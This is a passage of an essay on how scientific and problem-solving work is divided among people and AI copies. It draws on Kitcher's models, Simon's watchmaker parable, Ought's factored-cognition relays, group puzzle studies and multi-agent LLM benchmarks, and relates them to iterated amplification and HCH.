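Kitcher gets a similar result for rival theories. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of one theory at 0.51 and of its rival at 0.49. If everyone works on the first, the community wins a large prize if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so the average gain is 2% of the prize. If the community splits up to give both theories a fair trial, it wins a smaller prize, but only when the true theory overcomes its problems and the false one doesn't. Suppose the smaller prize is half the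 large one, and a true theory with enough people working on it has a one in two chance of overcoming its problems. Then splitting up gains 25% of the large prize on average.

### When nobody wants to go first

The happy result depends on the shape of the return function. In many fields one person with a new method can do almost nothing, and progress speeds up only once a critical mass of people has joined. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped function. If M is the number of workers at which a method reaches its ceiling, then for any n below M

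pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/M) / M²

Suppose there are 1,000 chemists and a method needs 100 of them to reach its maximum chance of success. When all 1,000 use crystallography, each has a 0.05% chance of the prize. The first to switch to the other method would have a chance of about 0.009%, so nobody switches. The egoists would stay at some of the best splits if they could reach one, but like the truth-seekers, they are stuck with everyone using crystallography.

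Kitcher describes this as a problem for communities that are too big, but he makes clear that it depends on how many people a method needs. If ten chemists were enough to bring model-building to its ceiling, the first defector among the 1,000 would have a 0.84% chance and would leave at once. In Kitcher's equations, the number needed is a fixed share of the community, so it grows with the community.

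His remedy is a little local autocracy, where a laboratory director can take her graduate students with her when she switches methods. The group may then be large enough to make the switch worthwhile. In the example with 1,000 chemists, six people who switch together each have a 0.052% chance, slightly better than if they had stayed. After that, others also do better by joining them.

### The priority rule and what scientists would have to know

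The philosopher Michael Strevens used a similar model to defend the priority rule, by which the first to make a discovery gets all the credit and anyone who finishes a week later gets none. He compared it with a scheme that rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Both schemes spread scientists over several projects, but more of them join the most promising project under the priority rule. In his model, that division is closer to the ideal.

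Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that scientists in these models know far too much. Each scientist knows how many people work on every project and each project's exact return function. To test how much this matters, they simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects, one needing more people than the other. They placed the scientists at random on a surface where distance represents how hard it is to communicate, and varied how far each scientist could see.

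When each scientist could see the whole community, which required a range of about 24 units, the simulation reproduced the earlier results. At 12 units or less, most scientists worked on the easier project, although the community needed most of them on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues thinks that both projects are nearly empty, and when both are nearly empty, one more person seems to add the most to the easier one.

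Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists see what everyone else was doing but disagree about how easy the projects were, which did less damage. Even when the typical error was as large as the true value for the harder project, only 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. The figure rose to nearly 12% when the real difference between the projects was bigger. So knowing what everyone else is doing seems to matter much more than having accurate return functions, which can be fairly wrong without ruining the result, at least if the errors average out as they did in this simulation.

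They also doubt that a method has an objective chance of 0.5. Phlogiston chemists were never going to discover how burning works, so their chance was zero, and for the people who thought that DNA carried heredity it was one. Any figure in between is someone's estimate of whether the method will succeed. Kitcher had anticipated this objection for some cases, since chemists who have tried both methods on many similar molecules can estimate the chances from past results. But that helps least with a new kind of problem, where the choice of method is hardest.

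These objections weaken the case for the priority rule most. If scientists already crowd onto the project that looks best, a rule that draws more of them there makes the crowding worse, and Muldoon and Weisberg think it might leave the other project with nobody.

### Where rival methods come from

Kitcher's chemists also all want the structure of the same molecule, and would all accept the same evidence that someone had found it. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, point out that a prize only makes sense when people share a standard like this. Where a field has several standards, they argue, scientists behave more like people choosing a computer operating system. Each new adopter makes a standard more attractive by adding a colleague to work with and another person who cares about its problems. Competition for credit still spreads out scientists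 who share a standard, but the field as a whole tends toward a single standard.

Nor do the chemists ever have to invent a method. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) drops this assumption for theories. New theories take work to create, and the people who create them are the same people who could be developing old ones. In its model, the value of contributing to a theory is

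(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

where A is the number of people now working on the theory, P is the number of contributions anyone has ever made to it, and α measures how much people gain by working together. A brand new theory has no adopters and no contributions, so contributing to it is always worth 1. Suppose α is 2. A theory with nine adopters and 99 past contributions is also worth 100/100 = 1, and the next scientist is as likely to start something new as to join. In simulations, theories rise and give way to others in a recurring cycle. The community avoids settling on one theory forever, and it also avoids having as many theories as scientists.

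Both additions matter for amplification. Copies of one person presumably share her standards, so Kitcher's simple case probably applies to them. The drawback is that she will never hear from a group that disagrees with her about what counts as a good answer. Someone in the question tree also has to think of model-building before anyone can try it.

### Followers, mavericks and explorers

A model with only two methods cannot be used to study how researchers find new ones. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore built a model in which scientists move over a landscape of approaches, which Weisberg (2010) describes in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each of 10,201 squares on a grid stands for one narrow approach to a topic, and its height stands for how significant the results would be. Most of the landscape is flat, apart from two hills. A scientist learns the height of a square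 by standing on it, and can see what others have found on the eight squares around her.

The simulated scientists follow one of three rules:

- Controls ignore everyone else, climb when they can, and occasionally set off in a random direction.
- Followers go to the best neighboring square that someone has already tried, if it beats their own.
- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has tried, and turn back when their results get worse.

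Followers did badly. A community of 200 found both peaks in only 12% of runs, and 400 followers explored 17% of the significant squares. Ten controls, who learned nothing from one another, found both peaks in 95% of runs, although some runs took tens of thousands of steps. Mavericks did far better than either group. Even small groups of mavericks always found the peaks, and 400 of them explored 90% of the significant squares in 200 steps.

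A few mavericks also made followers more useful by opening up areas that the followers then explored. When Weisberg made each maverick step cost ten times as much as a follower step, communities made up only of mavericks still did best unless money was so short that they had to stop after about 25 steps. He had expected mixed communities to do best once mavericks were expensive.

Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, thinks this result is unfair to followers. Weisberg and Muldoon counted only the first visit to a square, so a follower who repeats someone else's work contributes nothing, but real scientists seldom set out to repeat work. In her model, nobody does so on purpose. Explorers look for approaches as different as possible from what others have tried, and extractors look for new approaches close to the best results so far.

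When her scientists could see and move only to neighboring squares, communities of explorers were still the fastest. When they could see and move up to ten squares away, which Thoma considers more realistic, mixed communities won. After 50 rounds, 40 scientists had on average found this much of the total significance:

| Community | Share found |
|---|---|
| All explorers | 20% |
| All extractors | 25% |
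| 40% explorers, 60% extractors | 42% |

The explorers found the hills, and the extractors searched them thoroughly. But in these mixed groups, extractors made more significant discoveries per move than explorers. A scientist who only wants good results would therefore choose to be an extractor, and the community would be worse off if everyone did. Thoma suggests that this is why science gives extra credit for novelty, which gives scientists a reason to explore.

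More information didn't always help. When scientists could see the whole landscape and go anywhere, every kind of community did worse than at a range of ten squares. All the extractors rushed to whichever hill had produced the best result and left the other hill only half explored. Weisberg reports a similar result from the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who simulated groups of ten scientists testing two hypotheses. The groups found the truth more often when each scientist shared results with only two neighbors in a ring than when everyone shared with everyone, but the fully connected groups were about five times faster when they got it right. Apparently a run of misleading early results can persuade everyone at once if everyone sees it.

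This can be reconciled with Muldoon and Weisberg's finding that scientists who see little of what others are working on make poor choices, because the two findings involve different kinds of information. It is useful to know which projects have enough people, but it can be harmful to know too early which one seems to be winning.

### The overseer as philosopher-monarch

Kitcher introduces his problem by asking the reader to imagine being a philosopher-monarch who judges the merits of theories unerringly and has complete control over the scientific workforce. The overseer in iterated amplification has that control but can make mistakes about which theories are good. If training works as intended, copies of the assistant have no careers to protect and do the work she assigns. She can tell 47 of them to build models without offering a prize, and she doesn't have to pay explorers a bonus for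 taking the worse job. She can also give each copy an assignment and hide the other copies' early results from it, which gives her the useful kind of information without the harmful kind. Factored cognition already hides those results.

The overseer loses the egoists' ability to correct a bad allocation. In the prize-seeking community, nobody has to decide that crystallography is overcrowded, because a researcher who wants the prize notices and leaves. If the overseer sends every copy to crystallography, they all stay there.

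But the overseer needs to know less than Kitcher's formula suggests. If she has no idea which method is better, she can split the copies equally. With the original numbers, this gives her a 0.795 chance of success, which matches the best split to three decimal places. If the methods respond slowly, with k at 0.02, an equal split gives 0.506, while the best split gives 0.515. An equal split does much worse only when she has too few copies to staff both methods. If each method follows the S-shaped curve and needs all 100 copies to reach its ceiling, an equal split gives 0.400, while assigning every copy to crystallography gives 0.500.

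So the exact split matters much less than having both methods on the list. An overseer who has never heard of model-building gets 0.500, no matter how well she manages the rest.

Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognize a right answer is a more serious problem. Suppose both groups always report a structure, and a group that fails reports a wrong one without realizing it. An overseer who can't test the structures can do no better than believe the crystallographers. With 53 of them at work, they are right with probability 0.498, which is slightly worse than if she had never divided the labor. The entire gain from 0.500 to 0.795 depends on being able to tell which group has succeeded. This is often possible for a molecule, but amplification was designed for questions whose answers nobody can easily check. For those questions, the overseer may get no benefit from using a second method.

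### Handing the question to a simulated community

She could also try to delegate the judging. Whether this can work is one of the main disagreements about HCH, the idealized tree in which a person consults unlimited copies of herself.

Critics of HCH say that it would fail for the same reasons large bureaucracies do, and that bad incentives only partly explain those failures. Most people in bureaucracies mean well, but someone who doesn't know a subject can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake. She can ask another person to pick the expert, but she probably doesn't know enough to recognize a good judge of experts either. Hardwig noticed the same regress when a layperson checks one expert by asking another. The critics add that if the person at the top doesn't convey what she wants, nobody below her can correct the mistake, because only she knows what she meant.

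Defenders answer that she need not divide the question herself, because she could pass it word for word to a scientific community made of copies. Many teams would try different approaches, others would criticize and summarize their work, and others would decide which approaches deserved more effort. At every level, copies could ask what an unclear instruction meant and look back at the context it came from. HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to looking for mistakes because, unlike real bureaucracies, it doesn't have to economize on people or deal with clashing interests.

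This answers Kitcher's problem quite well. A person who understands why the chemists failed can tell each copy to list every method it can think of and choose one at random. Since an equal split is usually nearly as good as the best one, the community doesn't need a prize or a monarch who knows the return functions. Different teams might also come up with methods that she would not have thought of in her first 15 minutes.

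It is less convincing as an answer to the critics, who reply that a question written in English already only approximates what the person wants to know. Software engineers often receive a full description of a problem and still build the wrong thing. A community of copies could ask her to clarify, but only if it notices that something is unclear. She also cannot tell from watching the community work whether it asked the right questions, unless she already knows what they are.

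The defenders are betting, without claiming certainty, that a carefully chosen person, or better a team with good tools, would see most of these dangers and use the copies to look for the rest. The critics want a list of the dangers beforehand, and the defenders reply that if anyone could write the complete list, there would be little need for a human in the system. Both points seem fair. The regress about experts is probably less hopeless than the critics suggest, because a layperson can sometimes see that an argument has failed to survive criticism even if she could not have criticized it herself. This gives her a reason to reject some answers, but several may remain.

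The case is harder to make for iterated amplification than for HCH, as at least one defender accepts. Setting up a scientific community for every question takes an enormous number of copies, and the training loop allows the person only a fixed number of subquestions. If she has five, too few to send 53 to one method and 47 to the other, she can ask for one answer by crystallography and one by model-building, and use the other three to find out which to believe.

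## Programming by relay and the problems that can be split

A person who can ask only a few subquestions needs each one to make sense to a worker who doesn't know the rest of the problem. From September to November 2018, Ought, the organization that set out to test factored cognition, watched programmers try to work this way. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem and then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work.

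The problems in Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A chain of players ended when one of them computed the answer the website accepted.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In relay, they spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough to solve many of them if no time had been lost in handing over. But Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone for inexperienced players, since they made no rigorous comparison. The volunteers also spread their effort over many problems,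 and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

Some chains went well. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns. On another problem, 13 turns produced an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who made a lot of progress on a problem about the digits of numbers but never got the right answer. One line of their code contained a bug that was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't long enough for that.

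One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when earlier players had left a small, well-defined task. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding what it is for.

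Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of new work and each player spends r minutes of a 10-minute turn catching up. The chain then needs 60/(10 − r) players. If catching up takes five minutes, the chain needs 12 players and two hours. At eight minutes it needs 30 players and five hours, and at ten minutes it never finishes. Catching up also tends to take longer as the notes pile up, unless someone gives up a turn to tidy them, as some players did.

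Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, software that arranges work as a tree of questions and shows each worker only one part of it. In most sessions, seven to ten people answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. In its update on the second half of 2018, Ought said participants could probably learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It called all these experiments exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It also came to think that short time limits made people frantic, and that limiting how much each worker could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters each way, would be better.

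### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon had explained decades earlier why some work survives interruption and some doesn't. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

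Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The chance that Tempus finishes a watch he has started is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

while the chance that Hora finishes a subassembly is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch, a figure he reached by multiplying three ratios. Tempus completes only 1 assembly per watch, while Hora completes 111. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, 20 times as much as Hora, who loses about 5. Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly. The product is 20 × 20,000 / 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

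The true figure is about half of that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an engineering course at MIT, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing the error and gives a corrected calculation. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding one more part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to build everything that comes before that part. So the expected number of steps to assemble k parts is

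Sₖ = T + T·Sₖ₋₁, with S₀ = 0

which adds up to

Sₖ = T(Tᵏ − 1)/(T − 1)

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Watchmaker | Parts in each assembly | Assemblies per watch | Steps per watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus | 1,000 | 1 | 2,316,257 |
| Hora | 10 | 111 | 1,174 |

Hora is therefore about 1,973 times as fast. Saltzer traces the mistake to the ratio of 20, which compares the work lost per interruption when it should compare the work lost per completed assembly. Hora finishes nine attempts out of ten, so he adds an average of 9.6 parts per attempt rather than five. Replacing five with 9.6 roughly halves Simon's answer.

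Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a thousand, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If nobody ever calls, Tempus finishes sooner, because he needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110. Splitting up work adds steps, so it is worthwhile only when something would otherwise destroy unfinished work.

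Each player in the relay had to stop after ten minutes, much as the phone interrupted the watchmakers. A fast test for prime numbers was a stable subassembly, since it still worked after its author had left. A half-formed idea about how to solve the problem was more like one of Tempus's unfinished watches. The author could describe it in the notes, but the next player had to spend time rebuilding it.

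Simon extended the parable to problem-solving, where a partial result can serve as a subassembly if people can recognize it as progress. He gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he would need only about 500. The 41 relay players had no similar signal to show which lines of their program were right.

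### Rooms and cubicles

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

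Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference. If we list the cubicles room by room in a table of these rates, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Over a short period, each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

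A subanswer, like a thermometer reading, is a summary. It condenses what happened in one part of the tree, and it is enough if the other parts don't need more detail.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature because they are the ones that had time to evolve. This is a good reason to expect them among organisms but not among questions, because a hard question doesn't have to survive interruptions to exist. Even when there is a good way to split a question, it may be hard to find. Saltzer warns that the right hierarchy can be hidden among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

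In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers finds near-decomposability a little optimistic even for natural systems. Some connections cut across the hierarchy, and because they are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict in any general way. A weak connection can then matter a great deal. The relay's one-line bug, for example, probably kept 41 people from getting the answer.

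### When a question can be split

For isolated workers to answer a question together, it has to meet roughly these conditions:

1. The work on one part needs few facts from the work on the others.
2. The person who splits the question can state each subquestion without explaining the whole problem.
3. Someone can combine the answers without redoing the work behind them.

The Project Euler problem about writing 100 as a sum meets all three. Let p(n, m) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers no larger than m. Each of these sums either contains m or doesn't, so

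p(n, m) = p(n, m − 1) + p(n − m, m)

For instance, p(5, 3) = p(5, 2) + p(2, 3) = 3 + 2 = 5. A worker asked to find p(60, 12) needs to know only those two numbers, and whoever asked for it only has to add. The answer to the original problem is p(100, 99) = 190,569,291. A tree that splits the question all the way down has at least that many leaves, but it contains only about 10,000 different subquestions. If the workers can look up one another's earlier answers, the job becomes quite small.

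Before any of this can start, someone has to think of sorting the sums by whether they contain m, and finding that split takes most of the thinking. In a relay, a player has to have the idea within ten minutes of first reading the problem, or leave behind something that helps the next player have it.

Ought demonstrated the same thing in a purer form with Affable, a program that records how a person answers questions and reuses the steps. The demonstration used the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any computation. Ought reports that after a programmer had worked through two small expressions, Affable could evaluate any other expression by itself. So isolated workers can calculate anything a computer can, in tiny steps. But somebody has to know which calculation would answer the question, and nobody knows this for the questions that motivated iterated amplification. An experiment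 in which language models solved a million-step puzzle avoided this difficulty because the researchers supplied the decomposition.

People who hire crowdworkers online have long split work into smaller pieces. According to *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), about 30% of crowdworkers' submissions are low quality, and small changes in the instructions change what they do. The usual remedy is a workflow, which breaks the task into a series of very small ones. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018) that such workflows constrain complex work.

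A workflow could get in the way when a crowd writes an encyclopedia article, because the planner has to choose the scope and the sections before anyone has gathered the material. A writer may then find that two sections cover the same ground, or that the most important topic isn't in the outline, but her small task doesn't include changing the outline.

Iterated amplification is more flexible than this because the person reads each answer before choosing her next subquestion, so she can drop a bad plan after one reply. But a worker lower down can object to a badly chosen question only in the answer, and may not know enough about the rest of the problem to see that anything is wrong.

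### The hardest exercise in the textbook

A demanding test of these conditions is to give the hardest exercise in a textbook to people who haven't read the book and can each work on it only briefly. Ought suggests asking what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Someone who has never heard of this area of physics probably can't learn enough to answer in 15 minutes.

Suppose she has helpers who know as little as she does. She can ask one what supersymmetry is, but the reply will contain several terms she doesn't know either. If she asks about those too, she soon needs to keep dozens of definitions in her head at the same time, along with how they fit together. Giving each of 500 workers one page of the book wouldn't help much, because page 400 relies on many of the pages before it.

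She also doesn't know what to ask about the exercise itself, since the earlier chapters teach readers which calculations are worth doing. If a helper sends back an equation, she would have to learn the theory to judge whether it belongs in the solution. The exercise fails all three conditions, at least for a small group of people.

### Many short workers or one long learner

Supporters of HCH, the ideal version with unlimited copies, often say it is promising because it would do as well as one person who thought for a very long time. This sounds plausible for house-hunting. Suppose a buyer wants to judge 24 neighborhoods in each of 200 cities on 24 features, such as safety and price. At 15 minutes each, these 115,200 judgments would take her about 14 years of full-time work. A large enough group of copies could make them all at once, and other copies could then compare the 4,800 neighborhoods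 in pairs until one was left.

Skeptics reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because house-hunting is easy to split up. A year of studying physics is different, because by December the student can ask questions that would have meant nothing to her in January, whereas each new copy in the tree starts out as she was in January. The copies can leave notes, but notes take time to read and don't always pass on what matters. Many people have read a great scientist's notebooks without learning to do what the scientist did.

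Supporters answer that the comparison with long thought was only meant to help people picture the idea. Their argument requires a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert, no matter how they do it. For example, a vast number of copies of a business owner might draft a contract as well as a lawyer could, even though their work would look nothing like a legal education.

Supporters also say that the human experiments were much too small to settle the matter. The tree in Ought's thought experiment contains about 2,500 hours of work on a single question, while the whole relay experiment contained 48 hours, divided among 40 problems. Supporters had in mind far larger trees, in which software would reuse earlier answers and ways of splitting questions. They never expected a handful of people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook unaided. They say Ought picked such hard tasks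 because success would have been strong evidence for the approach, while failure would have been only weak evidence against it.

This is a fair defense against the evidence from 2018, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a supporter can blame any failure on the tree being too small. It would be more informative to test whether 100 people do better than ten, and whether the same people improve with practice. Ought didn't design its early experiments to measure either.

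Iterated amplification may not require the overseer to solve the problem, only to judge an answer that an AI system proposes. Judging may be easier to divide among workers than solving. A worker who can't do the textbook exercise might still be able to check whether one line of a written solution follows from the line before. Ought moved toward evaluation, and in 2020 it published a report on experiments in which people evaluated arguments about movie reviews one step at a time. However, every step may look correct on its own even if the whole solution answers a different question from the one in the textbook.

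### What language models can hand over

The textbook exercise is a less natural test now that the workers can be language models. A model has already learned from many physics books, so the workers at the leaves of the tree no longer start out ignorant of the subject. If distillation works, each new version of the assistant also starts with some of what workers in earlier trees figured out. The skeptics' objection still applies when a question needs ideas that aren't in any book, because some worker has to come up with them during the search and explain them to the others in messages.

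Anthropic's experience in 2025 fits the three conditions well. Its agents could divide up a search for companies' board members because each company could be searched independently, but the stages of a single software project depend on each other too much to be divided this way.

Handing work to a fresh agent sometimes gets better results than letting the first one continue. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) describes one person's work with AI agents on an unsolved problem about the autocorrelation inequality. The author kept the best solutions so far in a public repository, along with the code for improving them and a detailed handoff document. A fresh agent that started from a comprehensive handoff document did better than one that had been running for a long time with its full history in context, because it didn't revisit dead ends.

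That result is surprising if you assume that the worker with the longest memory has the advantage, though it comes from one person's experience. The contents of the notes probably matter a lot. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* cites an experiment in which people took turns improving how they used a tool. Passing on a theory of why a method worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting. The handoff approach in the mathematics project also drew on the memory of one person, who worked with one agent after another and had learned which notes the next one would need.

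## Letters-to-numbers puzzles and whether groups beat their best member

Iterated amplification rests on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of an assistant can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to the success of human organizations.

But organizations also have more people, time and money than an individual does. Testing whether working together helps requires comparing a group with the same number of people working separately. Psychologists have done this with small groups solving puzzles.

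### Ten letters, ten numbers

In a letters-to-numbers puzzle, each letter from A to J stands for a different number from 0 to 9, and the players try to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then guess what a letter stands for, and the experimenter tells them whether they are right.

If the answer to A + B is DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so adding all ten letters always gives the letters for 4 and 5. Many players might not think of this, but anyone who hears the idea can see that it works.

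In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and three other researchers gave these puzzles to individuals and to groups of two to five people. Jarrett's *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (2006) reports that 760 students took part, which would fit 40 groups of each size and 200 people working alone. The researchers compared each group with the best of an equal number of individuals, so a group of five was compared with the best of five people working alone.

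Groups of three, four and five all beat the best individuals, needing fewer trials and proposing more complex equations. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006) got a similar result in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, with arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Their groups of three beat both pairs and the best individuals.

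### Why the best member is the harder standard

Suppose 30% of people can solve a certain puzzle alone, and groups of four solve it 60% of the time. The groups do twice as well as the average person. But if four people work separately, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

So the groups did worse than four people working separately would have done if someone had picked out the correct answer. If each of n people independently succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A group can beat its average member just by listening to its best one, even if it does so only some of the time. To beat its best member, it has to gain something from working together.

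Strictly speaking, amplification only has to meet the easier standard, because the assumption compares the team with a single copy, which is only as good as the average copy. If an assistant is right 30% of the time, an overseer who asked it four times and always recognized a correct answer would choose one 76% of the time, and the assistant could learn from her choices.

However, this depends on an ability she often won't have on the questions amplification is for. It also doesn't help with a question that no copy ever gets right, since the formula gives zero when p is zero. For those questions, the copies have to produce an answer together that none could produce alone, so the harder standard is the one that matters in the long run.

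### When truth wins

Psychologists say that "truth wins" in a group if one member's correct answer is enough to convince the others. Someone has to find the answer and say it, and the others have to know enough to recognize that it is right. The idea of adding all ten letters easily meets these conditions.

In the usual version of Peter Wason's card task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

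In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students working alone solved a version of this task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. At that individual rate, the chance that a group of six includes at least one person who could have solved it alone is only 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43%. So some groups probably reasoned their way to an answer that none of their members would have found alone. The study had only 20 groups, but the difference is large enough to be good evidence that discussion can do more than pick out the best member.

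Groups did less well in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, where four people had to work out a rule from examples. They matched only the second-best of four individuals at finding correct rules, but matched the best at rejecting rules that the evidence had ruled out. This makes sense because one counterexample can show that a rule is wrong, while no number of fitting examples can prove it right, so a member who has found the right rule may need another member's support.

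Choosing between two designs for a city's transit system is more like finding a rule than like the card task. An overseer might learn from a subanswer that one design has a fatal flaw. If neither design has a fatal flaw, a copy that has correctly identified the better one may be unable to prove it to her.

Discussion can also make a group perform worse. Jarrett notes that individuals may do better than groups at brainstorming. A common explanation is that only one person can speak at a time, so the others forget their ideas or keep them to themselves. Copies that write separately don't have this problem, so isolating them is useful when an overseer wants a long list of methods to try.

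But the correct answer is less likely to win when copies work in isolation. Suppose five of six copies choose E and 4 on the card task, and one chooses E and 7. An overseer who sees only their answers will probably side with the five, especially if she doesn't know that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In a discussion, the sixth copy could ask the others what they expected to learn from the 4. The overseer can imitate this by asking for reasons and showing the sixth copy's argument to a fresh copy, but each exchange uses one of her subquestions.

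In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether the value of a group depends on task complexity, which they measured by how many components a task has and how much these depend on one another. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones.

That supports the assumption less than it might seem to, because amplification needs better answers, which the researchers distinguish from efficiency. Gaskell (2022), in *Brain power*, quotes their advice that managers choosing between a group and individuals should also consider whether they want the best possible score or a score close to it that takes less effort.

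The people in these groups were interacting, so the result need not conflict with the finding that questions are hard to split when their parts depend on one another. When the parts of a task are closely connected, people may gain more from talking and less from working on the parts in isolation.

### Teams of agents on the same budget

Human groups are only a rough guide to copies of a language model, and researchers can now test teams of models directly. Anthropic's research team of agents did far better than a single agent, but Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to the extra tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to give one agent and a team the same budget, prompts and tools. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Besides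 the single agent, there were four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work in isolation, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results, over several rounds.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** there is an orchestrator, but the agents can also send some messages to one another.

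The centralized team most resembles amplification, with a model in the overseer's place. The table compares it and the independent team with a single agent. The changes are relative, so an improvement from 35% to 63% is listed as an 81% increase.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% | 0% |
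| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all the tasks and all four kinds of team. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each combination covered only 20 problems. The effects on finance and planning are much too large to dismiss as uncertain.

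The finance questions split naturally into separate topics. One agent could study regulatory news, another a company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent studied these topics one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

In the planning tasks, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The recipe took one instant look-up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Kim and colleagues think teams did badly here partly because messages used part of a fixed budget, leaving less for reasoning.

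Independent teams did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. Nobody compared their answers or took a vote, so a correct answer had little chance of being chosen. The result therefore doesn't show that isolated copies are useless. Debating teams did best on web browsing and office tasks, where they beat the single agent by 9% and 6%, but they did 42% worse than it on planning. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer.

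It isn't clear that the token budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, and they describe this as a larger token budget. If the teams did have more tokens, their gains in finance are less impressive and their losses in planning are worse.

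Amplification doesn't require equal budgets, but the comparison still matters. If one copy does as well as the group when it can think ten times as long, developers could train the next assistant on that longer thinking, much as Deep Cogito does, and wouldn't need the overseer.

### Stronger models and larger teams

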